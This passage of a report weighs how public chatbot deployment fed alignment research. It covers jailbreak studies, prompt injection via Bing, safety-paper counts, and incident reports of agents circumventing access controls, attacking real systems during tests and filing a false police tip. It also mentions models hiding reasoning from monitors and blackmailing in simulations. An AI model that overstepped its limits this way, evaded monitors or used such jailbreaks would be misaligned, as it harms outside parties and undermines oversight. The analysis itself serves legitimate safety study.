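The researchers then combined users' tricks to produce new attacks. Their method found at least one successful attack on GPT-4 for 80 percent of harmful requests, barely more than the 79 percent for an existing automated method. When they looked for several different attacks on the same request, their success rate was 60 percent, compared with 45 percent for the existing method. Real users mainly added variety, which developers need to defend a model against more than the most obvious tricks.

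A small amount of real data can have a large effect. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a filter that recognises harmful requests and answers. Only 1,888 of its 86,759 training examples were prompts from real users, but nearly half contained artificial prompts that an AI had rewritten with tricks from real conversations. In a test, the filter reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8 to 2.4 percent.

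### Tests that models do not recognise

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual, so its test results may not show how it will treat real users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to solve this problem at OpenAI in 2026. Two of them had worked on the 2024 manipulation experiments.

The researchers took conversations between users and an existing model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. A new model then wrote the next reply, and an AI grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If OpenAI later released the new model, the researchers could compare their predictions with how it behaved in real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data.

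When asked to judge whether conversations were tests, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1 percent of simulated conversations and at least 98.9 percent of traditional tests. It often relied on obvious clues in the traditional tests, such as exam-style questions, so more carefully written artificial tests might be harder to spot.

The simulation also predicted well which problems would become more or less common. Among problems whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses. It predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change.

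The simulation's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35 per 100,000. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues blame this mostly on differences between the simulated software and the real product. They also found that the method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, although they ran this check when they already knew about the problem.

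Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were wrong by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for data that was two to three years old. Errors were about 37 times larger for problems involving software tools or long tasks than for other problems.

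Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies by how often they misbehaved. For the 11 models they could compare, the ranking almost exactly matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates its test conversations. Real prompts therefore added little to this ranking. The two rankings may match because both methods mostly detect ordinary faults, even though Anthropic designed Petri to look for rarer and more serious ones.

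For models that write software, internal use can replace public conversations. OpenAI's researchers tested their method on about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's staff, with an AI imitating the software tools. When this AI could consult the original session and the code as it was at the time, another AI could no longer tell the simulated sessions from the real ones.

Other researchers use far less real data, mainly to check whether their tests look realistic. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute used its own staff's sessions with a coding assistant. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well models recognise tests, contains 333 real sessions. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used only 20 WildChat conversations and ten of one researcher's own coding sessions.

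### How much use each result required

These results depended on very different amounts of use, and a company could have obtained most of them without a release as large as ChatGPT's.

| Result | Use behind it | Least deployment likely to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's range of tasks | About 5,000 customers | Limited access |
| Simulated users that behave like people | A million volunteered conversations | A public trial |
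| Manipulation after training on approval | None | None |
| Reward model for hearts | About 100 million messages | Mass release |
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users | A small trial that looked for it |
| Variety of jailbreaks | Two collections of a million conversations | A large public trial |
| Rates of common chatbot failures | 1.3 million conversations | Repeated trials |
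| Realistic coding tests | Staff sessions | Internal use |

The figure for InstructGPT comes from the reinforcement learning stage, in which customers supplied about six prompts each. For most of the project, OpenAI chose its users from a waiting list that began with its own employees, so these customers were not a random sample of the public. A wider release would have brought in a wider range of people, but OpenAI could also have invited such people without one.

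Meta's experiment is the clearest case for mass release. Users gave a heart to only about one message in 1,000, so collecting the 100,000 hearts in the training data would have taken roughly 100 million messages. Meta also tested each version of the assistant on at least a million prompts. With a tenth as many, even the 28 percent increase would have narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. However, Meta mainly gained a way to predict and increase users' approval, which is at least as useful for selling a chatbot as for making it safe.

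Jailbreaks are a better safety argument for collecting data at scale. WildChat yielded 3,903 kinds of jailbreak trick, and adding the second collection raised the total by almost half, so researchers were still far from having seen them all. Finding these tricks also requires users who are free to misbehave, and carefully chosen testers may be reluctant to do so. But the two collections together are tiny compared with ChatGPT's traffic.

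A sample of 10,000 replies would have about a 97 percent chance of containing at least one instance of a failure as common as calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. Even OpenAI's large simulations are too small to reliably catch much rarer failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss.

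Companies also keep private most of what they learn from mass release. Predictions based on OpenAI's recent private conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for those based on WildChat, but alignment researchers outside OpenAI cannot study those conversations. These researchers rely largely on conversations that volunteers agreed to publish, which include few examples of the long tasks that AI agents now carry out.

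## Failures first seen in deployed systems

AI companies keep most of their users' conversations private, but they sometimes publish incident reports. These reports are the most direct evidence for the claim that public use reveals failures that developers' own tests miss. The strength of each report as evidence depends on whether earlier tests had missed the failure, what research or safeguard followed, and whether a smaller group of users would also have found it.

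### Misuse of GPT-3

In March 2022 OpenAI reviewed almost two years of experience with its API. It had detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3, often for purposes it had not prepared for.

OpenAI had worried most about influence operations, in which a government or political group secretly spreads misleading content. It had also prepared for people using Codex, its programming model, to write malware. It focused its first rules and monitoring on these two dangers, but in practice it also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and with people role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI said it had not anticipated some kinds of misuse, and had anticipated others without expecting them to be so common. Spam was presumably one it had anticipated, since OpenAI had warned about it when it announced GPT-2. Deployment therefore partly corrected OpenAI's priorities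 among dangers it already knew about.

Deployment also showed that limiting the length of GPT-3's answers did little to prevent misuse. OpenAI had set the limit because people running earlier influence operations had written long articles. When it let a small number of customers generate longer text, the rate of rule-breaking changed little. OpenAI came to think short posts might be the greater risk, because people could use them to draw attention to misleading content.

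Existing safety tests had missed much of this misuse. OpenAI found that academic tests often measured something too narrow, such as gender bias about occupations, or grouped very different problems as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers mostly wanted GPT-3 to write. OpenAI built its own measures of toxicity and filters for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, and used them to clean the training data for later models. It had been less strict with GPT-3's data because it first saw the model as an internal research project.

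These were improvements in safety, but they taught researchers little about alignment. A model that writes spam on request is doing what its user wants. Knowing what people misuse a model for helps a company decide what the model should refuse, but it doesn't show how to make the model refuse reliably.

The review also supports limited access more than mass release. GPT-3 and InstructGPT began as private trials, and OpenAI kept its waiting list for most of the period the review covers. Some customers built products for the public, so OpenAI had not vetted everyone who used GPT-3. Still, OpenAI learned what the review describes before ChatGPT existed.

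### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023 to people it admitted from a waiting list. Within days, some of them published conversations in which the chatbot insulted users, threatened them or insisted on obvious errors. It sometimes called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for it. In the best-known case, it told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

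Microsoft said that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and admitted that it had not fully expected people to use a search tool for entertainment. On 17 February it limited people to five questions per chat and 50 per day. Shorter chats made the behaviour rarer, but its cause was still unexplained. Microsoft then gradually relaxed the limits.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab". This is doubtful for Bing, because Roose's conversation lasted about two hours and a paid tester could have had a similar one. In November 2022, apparently during an earlier trial, someone complained on a Microsoft support forum that a chatbot called Sydney was rude and hostile. If so, limited use had already revealed the problem, and the wider preview mainly created publicity that Microsoft could not ignore.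 OpenAI made a similar mistake in 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o despite the doubts of some expert testers.

Bing gave alignment researchers a memorable example of a chatbot with an unwanted personality. Anthropic used it in 2025 to introduce its work on "persona vectors", patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or a tendency to flatter. Developers can monitor these patterns to detect changes in a model's character during training or conversation. The incident gave the researchers a reason to study the problem, but they found the patterns in small open-weight models because Microsoft had never published the weights of the model behind Bing.

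A second line of research came from Bing's ability to read web pages. In 2023 Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues showed that instructions hidden in a page could take control of the chatbot. They demonstrated the same weakness in applications they had built, so they could have discovered it without Microsoft's product. But the Bing example made the weakness much harder to dismiss as theoretical.

### Jailbreaks and the research they prompted

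People began sharing jailbreaks within days of ChatGPT's launch. In one popular type, users asked the chatbot to play DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character who had no rules. OpenAI blocked some versions, and users wrote new ones.

Researchers already knew of the general weakness. In 2022 Anthropic had paid people to attack its models, and DeepMind had used one language model to find inputs that made another misbehave. The public added persistence and a large number of specific tricks. In *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreaks posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them worked about 95 percent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days, so making a failure public evidently does not ensure that a company fixes it.

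The most useful research tried to explain why jailbreaks work. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two causes:

- Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak can set these aims against each other, so that refusing would mean breaking another instruction.
- A model learns its abilities from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers. If someone makes a harmful request in an unusual form, the model may understand it perfectly well but not recognise it as something to refuse.

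The researchers used these two ideas to design new attacks, which worked better than those already circulating online. They concluded that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict between aims would remain and a larger model might have more abilities that its safety training did not cover. That conclusion also matters for much stronger systems. Among the incidents of 2022 and 2023, public jailbreaks are therefore the strongest evidence that mass release helped alignment research, although researchers still had to work out why the jailbreaks succeeded.

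Researchers found other important attacks without help from users. Also in 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues used open-weight models to calculate strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests. Their method also relied on downloadable weights, but many of the strings worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, which the researchers could use only through their public interfaces.

Anthropic has since tested a new set of filters for Claude, first with invited participants and then with the public. It offered the invited participants a prize for any single technique that would get Claude to answer all ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours, 183 participants failed to find one. This early version of the filters refused too many harmless requests, however, so Anthropic built a more practical one and let anyone attack it for a week in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four passed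 all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a technique that worked on every level. The filters and questions had changed, so the public may not have been better at finding jailbreaks than the invited participants. But Anthropic did get hundreds of people to attack its filters without making anything dangerous available, because it had chosen the questions itself.

### OpenAI's long-running model

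Problems increasingly came from models' actions rather than their writing, and by 2026 many of the most serious incidents involved AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks.

In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. When the model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way past it, whereas older models usually stopped and reported back.

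In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been instructed to report only inside the company, but the contest's rules required entrants to submit their results publicly. The model followed the contest's rules, getting past a restriction on outside access to do so. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and found a way around a control that had blocked its first attempt. It explained what it was doing in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning.

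OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. Many of its safeguards judged one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not. The company paused access and built a monitor that checks a model's entire course of action and can stop the model until the user has reviewed its actions. It also turned the incidents into new tests, and reported that models that did better on these tests behaved more safely in later use.

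In a finding closer to alignment research, OpenAI noticed that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. When it trained the new model to remember them better, the model followed them for longer. So some apparent disobedience was partly forgetfulness, which a company could easily miss if it tested models only on short tasks.

OpenAI then tested the new safeguards by replaying a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of these, the model tried to connect to other employees' computing resources without a good reason. OpenAI gave no success rate, and because it chose situations it already knew about, the replay can't show how well the safeguards would detect a new kind of failure. When OpenAI published the report, several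 weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards since then.

OpenAI argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. That is probably true, but the contest submission happened during an internal evaluation, not in an employee's everyday work. A sufficiently long and realistic test can apparently expose the same failures as real use. OpenAI had designed its earlier tests for models that worked for shorter periods, so it was unusually easy for real use to reveal failures those tests missed.

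### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic discovered its worst incidents of 2026 by reviewing old records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration let its actions reach real computers.

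To check whether Claude had simply misunderstood, the researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely and attacked anyway. According to Anthropic, the models' behaviour otherwise stayed fairly narrow. They kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done.

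Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It had also turned off the safeguards that its public models have, as it normally does for these tests. If Anthropic is right, the public could have used Claude for years without revealing the problem.

People outside the company found a related failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were again off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute reported this in August. Outside experts with special access, such as the institute's staff, are a third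 source of learning, alongside company employees and the public. In this case, they could use the model in a way that ordinary customers could not.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes less serious incidents. Claude ran commands on a server through a flaw in the server's software, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access control, and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic described the effects as minimal.

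Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a Philadelphia police form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

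Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude can't finish a task and works around a restriction when it should stop. OpenAI had used almost the same description three months earlier. The two companies have different models and training methods, so the shared problem is less likely to be a quirk of one product and more worth studying.

Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic found the October incidents mostly through a review of transcripts that began in July. Anthropic looked first at cybersecurity tests and later at other tests in which Claude could reach the internet. It had not finished checking its own staff's use of Claude when it published its report.

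Several safeguards followed the incidents of the summer and autumn. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that detects when a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. The filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Axios reported that reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous roles. In October, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, and it began changing Claude's training to make misbehaviour less likely. Most of these measures limit what a model can do, and Anthropic had not yet published results for the change in training, the only measure that tries to alter the model's inclinations.

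### Internal use and public use

The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that developers learn from watching models at work, although none of them involved the public. OpenAI concluded that its experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", but the details mostly support the first step of that policy, in which a small group uses a model under close supervision. OpenAI could find the failures, pause access and make repairs because few people were using the model and the company was monitoring them. This would have been much harder with millions of customers.

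Defenders of public release can reply that a company's employees are unusual users. They know how language models work, spend much of their time on programming and research, and have little reason to attack their employer's systems. Few would use a model to sell dubious medicine or confide in it late at night. Microsoft and OpenAI learned about Bing's hostility and GPT-4o's flattery from people who wanted conversation, and staff who used those models only for programming might never have noticed either problem.

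Developers have plenty of transcripts from training and testing, but the transcripts lack variety. After discovering that it had missed one incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of many kinds of test. An automatic filter for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. WildChat, by comparison, has only a million conversations. But software had generated many of the tasks in Anthropic's collection, and hundreds of millions of similar tasks can still leave out conversations with a teenager in distress or a determined fraudster.

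How much mass release helps researchers find failures depends on the type of failure. Flattery, jailbreaks and most misuse depend heavily on who is using a model and what they want. The failures of 2026 depended more on what the models could do and how long they kept trying. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been public for about nine months when it sent the false tip, but it was still a review of Anthropic's own tests that revealed the case. Failures of this second type will probably matter more as models become more capable, so the argument for mass release may be weakest for the failures that worry alignment researchers most.

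Companies can also get some variety in testers without a full release by inviting outside experts, paying ordinary people to try a model, or holding a public contest like Anthropic's. Criminals are harder to imitate because they won't answer an invitation and may put far more effort into a real attack than a tester would. A company may have to let criminals use a model to learn what they will do with it, at least while the model is weak enough for the damage to be tolerable.

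Internal use also harms people outside the company. Claude's actions in tests affected a university's server, government websites and the Philadelphia police, none of whom had agreed to take part in an experiment. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission to the model-training contest, but nobody could take back the new training method it revealed, which came from an unreleased OpenAI model. Other participants had already seen the method and used it to set further records. One of them was a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same contest.

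### The debate over withholding the strongest models

In November 2026, some Anthropic and OpenAI employees were questioning whether to release their companies' best models. Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people who knew about the internal discussions for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They told her that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that researchers had found these models difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician had also used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

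The people she interviewed disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One option was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and offer outsiders only products based on them, for uses such as science, mathematics or business. Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. The sources were anonymous and did not amount to a survey, so it is unclear how common each view was.

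OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow down its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how its own staff use a model. The spokesperson added that the company might hold back even when this was costly.

The incidents of 2026 support Anthropic's point, since models can do harm before anyone releases them. This is a reason to monitor internal use more closely, to give independent experts access to it, and perhaps not to train a model until those arrangements are ready. It doesn't show that public release would be safer.

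If developers withheld their models, their staff would still learn from using them internally, but researchers elsewhere would have to study older models, and some of those findings might not apply to the newest ones. Products built for scientists or businesses would help only if alignment researchers could also use them and examine the model's behaviour in enough detail.

### What incident reports leave out

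Companies decide which incidents to disclose and how much to reveal. OpenAI's 2022 review gave no figures for the different kinds of misuse, although the company said it was looking for ways to share incident statistics that year. Anthropic's October 2026 report did not name most of the organisations affected. Rijo points out that it also omitted the number of incidents, the number of transcripts Anthropic had checked and the proportion that contained a problem. Anthropic withheld some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in other people's systems and because the organisations had asked not to be named. But without rates, nobody outside the company can tell whether the behaviour is becoming more or less common. The best figure from these incidents, 9 of 43 runs, comes from a test by a government institute.

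Outside reviews do not fully solve the problem if the company controls their publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The reviewers could read only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to remove passages or veto the whole review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected later reviews to have different terms.

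Some failures also go unnoticed for a long time.

| Failure | First known case | Response or discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's hostility | Forum complaint, November 2022 | Microsoft shortened chats in February 2023 | About three months |
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April | Three days |
| Claude's unauthorised access in a test | January 2026 | Anthropic found it in August | About seven months |
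| Claude's false tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic told the police on 7 October | Nearly three months |

Public release has an advantage for obvious failures, because users notice them and complain. OpenAI reacted fastest to the failure that millions of people could see, while the longest delay involved a record that nobody had any reason to read. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the incident, which staff found only because they were gathering material to share with METR. However, four cases are too few for firm conclusions, and Anthropic may have found the false tip some time before it told the police.

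Public deployment has no advantage in revealing failures that users cannot see, and these may be missing from the record. OpenAI's long-running model explained what it was doing, and Anthropic reported that Claude had not tried to conceal its actions in the four cybersecurity incidents, so both companies could reconstruct events from what the models had written. Mills reports that some of the newest internal models hide their reasoning or give their monitors a false account of it. If that becomes common, incident reports will increasingly describe the models that are easiest to catch.

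The reports are also incomplete in a way that makes early release look more useful for finding failures. When a company finds and fixes a fault during testing, there is usually no incident to report. A list of incidents therefore consists mostly of failures that testing missed, and it can't show what share of all failures were discovered through use.

Researchers can study some hidden failures without waiting for an incident. Anthropic has published simulated cases in which AI agents altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person who was acting on their behalf. It regards these as early warnings, not real-world incidents. The simulations are meant to turn a vague worry into a specific behaviour that developers can measure and try to prevent. In Anthropic's earlier simulations, models resorted to blackmail, and the company has since reported substantial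 progress in reducing that behaviour. However, simulations can expose a failure only if a researcher has thought to look for it.

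## What counts of published papers show

Published papers cover more of alignment research than companies' incident reports do, because most papers come from universities and nonprofits. If early release sped up alignment research, the number of papers should have risen faster after it. If researchers were learning mainly from public use, many of the papers should rely on evidence from deployed systems. Several groups have counted safety papers and found that their number grew very rapidly, but that they contained almost no evidence from deployed systems.

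### Growth since 2020

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, mainly to see whether safety research deals with racism. They defined safety research narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. This is close to alignment research, but it also includes defences against malicious users.

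*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers only the three largest machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, but includes part of 2026.

| Year | Safety papers at ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) | Safety papers at three conferences (*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 (0.5%) | 26 (0.7%) |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 126 (0.7%) | 79 (0.8%) |
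| 2023 | 160 (1.5%) | 101 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 580 (4.0%) | 370 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 744 (6.1%) |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | not counted | 999 (8.3%) |

Both counts rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024. Researchers submit papers months before a conference, so many of the 2023 papers were under way before ChatGPT came out. The 2024 conferences were the first for which most authors could have planned their work after its launch. But GPT-4 and Meta's first downloadable Llama models also appeared in 2023, so the timing alone doesn't show which release mattered.

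Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract. A first pass picked out 8,374 possible safety or ethics papers, and a second kept those in which safety or ethics was a main goal. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

To check the results, Silva and Oduro had a model from another company sort samples of the same papers. The two models sorted 98 percent of the papers the same way in the first pass and 85 percent in the second. Some agreement happens by chance, so Silva and Oduro calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.89 for the first pass but only 0.46 for the second. One of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and chose the original model's answer in 29 of 34 second-pass cases. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but the growth is probably real, because the first-pass counts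 rose in the same way.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports similar results, but they are weaker confirmation than they seem. It counts many of the same papers, using almost the same categories and a closely related language model. Any bias in the category definitions or the models could therefore affect both counts.

### How definitions change the figures

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks AI research worldwide, points out that no widely accepted standard defines what counts as AI safety research. Broader definitions produce larger totals and slower growth.

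Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched titles and abstracts for words such as "harm", "risk" and "jailbreak", and for particular dangers such as toxicity and misinformation. At NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language-processing conferences, they found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9 percent of the total, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or 12 percent. They had too many papers to check by hand, and warned that their method was better for trends than for precise numbers. A keyword search can't distinguish papers about dangerous AI from papers that use "risk" in its statistical sense.

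Other broad counts show growth too. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted 1,278 papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences in 2024, up 29 percent from 992 in 2023. Silva and Oduro's narrower count more than tripled over the same year. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers published about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023. The yearly number quadrupled over that period, with an especially large increase in 2023. Even so, safety made up only about 2 percent of AI research.

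Comparing two studies shows how much the count of safety papers depends on the definition of safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, identified 6,442 safety and ethics papers among 102,329 from twelve conferences. Silva and Oduro matched many of these with papers in their own collection. Roytburg and Miller had classified 1,882 of the matched papers as safety. In their first pass, Silva and Oduro classified only 27 percent of those 1,882 as safety, 31 percent as reliability research and 32 percent as general machine learning. Their classifications matched Roytburg and Miller's much more closely for ethics papers.

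Silva and Oduro's rules also affect the trend, because they classify an attack on an image-recognition system as reliability research but an attack on a language model as safety research. A researcher who moved from image recognition to chatbots after 2022 would add to their count of safety papers without changing a broader count. This could explain why safety's share of papers rose about sixfold between 2022 and 2025 under the narrow definition but by only a third in Chalkidis and Søgaard's count. Some of the apparent growth in alignment research may come from people applying familiar methods to a new kind of model.

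Safety research in the broad sense was also growing long before chatbots. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, found by November 2023. The number published each year had been rising since 2016, which they attributed partly to the spread of deep learning. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, a problem for almost any machine learning system.

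### Growth of the whole field

AI research as a whole also expanded. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the number of papers at five leading conferences rose from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) provides a baseline for the years around ChatGPT's release. It counts the papers at five conferences and, separately, those with "language model" among their keywords.

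| Papers | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics (Khanbayov and Kurban) | 8,733 | 19,800 | 2.3 times |
| Language models (Khanbayov and Kurban) | Under 340 | 3,720 | At least 11 times |
| Generative AI (Chalkidis and Søgaard) | About 900 | About 9,000 | About 10 times |
| Safety, broad definition (Chalkidis and Søgaard) | About 600 | Over 2,000 | At least 3 times |
| Safety, narrow definition (*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*) | 48 | 744 | 15.5 times |

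The overall growth in papers at the three machine learning conferences explains little of the growth in narrowly defined safety research. If safety had kept its 2022 share of papers, they would have published about 118 safety papers in 2025, not 744.

The growth of safety research looks less exceptional when compared with other research on language models. Under the narrow definition, safety research grew somewhat faster than language-model research, but under the broad one it grew only about a third as fast as research on generative AI. These comparisons are rough because the studies cover different conferences, but they give little evidence that safety research grew much faster than other work on the same models. For alignment progress by a given capability level, growth relative to this other work matters more than safety's rising share of all papers, because much of the other work aims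 to make models more capable. However, paper counts miss the large amount of capabilities research that companies never publish.

### What the papers are about

Three topics make up 72 percent of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Interpretability accounts for 761, red-teaming for 422 and alignment training, which includes methods such as RLHF, for 398. By contrast, only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, are mainly about four subjects closely tied to catastrophic risk:

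- 14 on scheming and deception, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it
- 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities
- 2 on control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned
- 1 on biological risks

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found a larger but still small share, about 4 percent, for the same four subjects. The most recent papers it counted are from 2026, when safety research was larger.

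Safety research topics shifted as chatbots spread. In 2020, 56 percent of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted were about understanding models, mostly through interpretability. By 2025 that share had fallen to 33 percent, while the share about attacking, testing or constraining models had risen from 18 to 60 percent. The share about agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems behave, fell from 18 percent to 0.6 percent.

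The number of papers on agent foundations hardly changed between 2020 and 2025, although their share of safety papers fell from 18 percent to 0.6 percent. There were six among the 34 safety papers in 2020, and about eight among the far larger total in 2025. Over the same period, the number of papers on understanding models rose from about 19 to more than 400. The new research on chatbots mostly added to work on older topics instead of replacing it. However, the counts can't show whether more people would have taken up theory if chatbots had not become so popular.

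Conference papers are also a poor guide to how many people work on some of the topics they cover least, such as control, because researchers often publish that work elsewhere. These two counts exclude workshop papers, preprints, company reports and posts on forums such as LessWrong, so they leave out OpenAI's and Anthropic's incident reports and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report.

### Evidence from deployed systems

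Silva and Oduro also recorded what kind of evidence each paper used. Among the 2,182 safety papers, 93.8 percent relied on automated metrics, such as a program that scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. Only 0.8 percent, about 17 papers in six years, drew on deployed systems, compared with 4.8 percent of ethics papers. Safety papers also rarely used studies with human participants (1.1 percent) or audits (0.4 percent).

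The 0.8 percent figure probably understates the influence of public use. The classifier used only titles and abstracts, so it could miss a paper that mentions its data source only in the body. It might also label a study as using only automated metrics when the study built its test from prompts in WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations. But even if the classifier missed nine in ten papers that used evidence from deployed systems, the true share would be only about 8 percent.

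Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found a similar gap in research by the companies that have the most usage data. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five leading companies and six American universities, and classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. Over that period, the companies' safety research focused increasingly on alignment and on testing models before release, and less on bias.

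Only 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with risks such as misinformation and persuasion or with sensitive uses such as medicine and finance. Strauss and colleagues found four papers on moderation and filtering. Deployment has contributed more to filters than to any other safety technique, so companies evidently learned a lot about filters but published little of it.

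Their categories make research look more separate from deployment than it is. They label all alignment work "pre-deployment", which would include the training of InstructGPT, even though OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. They also use keywords to find research on risky uses, and some of the subjects covered, such as copyright, have little to do with alignment. Their finding is best read as evidence that little research has been published on how people use AI products and how that use affects them. It doesn't show that companies ignore usage data when they train models.

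Strauss and colleagues blame the gap partly on commercial incentives, since evidence of harm could lead to lawsuits or hurt sales. They also blame a belief among safety researchers that the main danger lies in the model itself and not in how people use it. Researchers outside the companies might study deployment more, but they can't see users' conversations, internal incident reports or the data that companies use to adjust their models.

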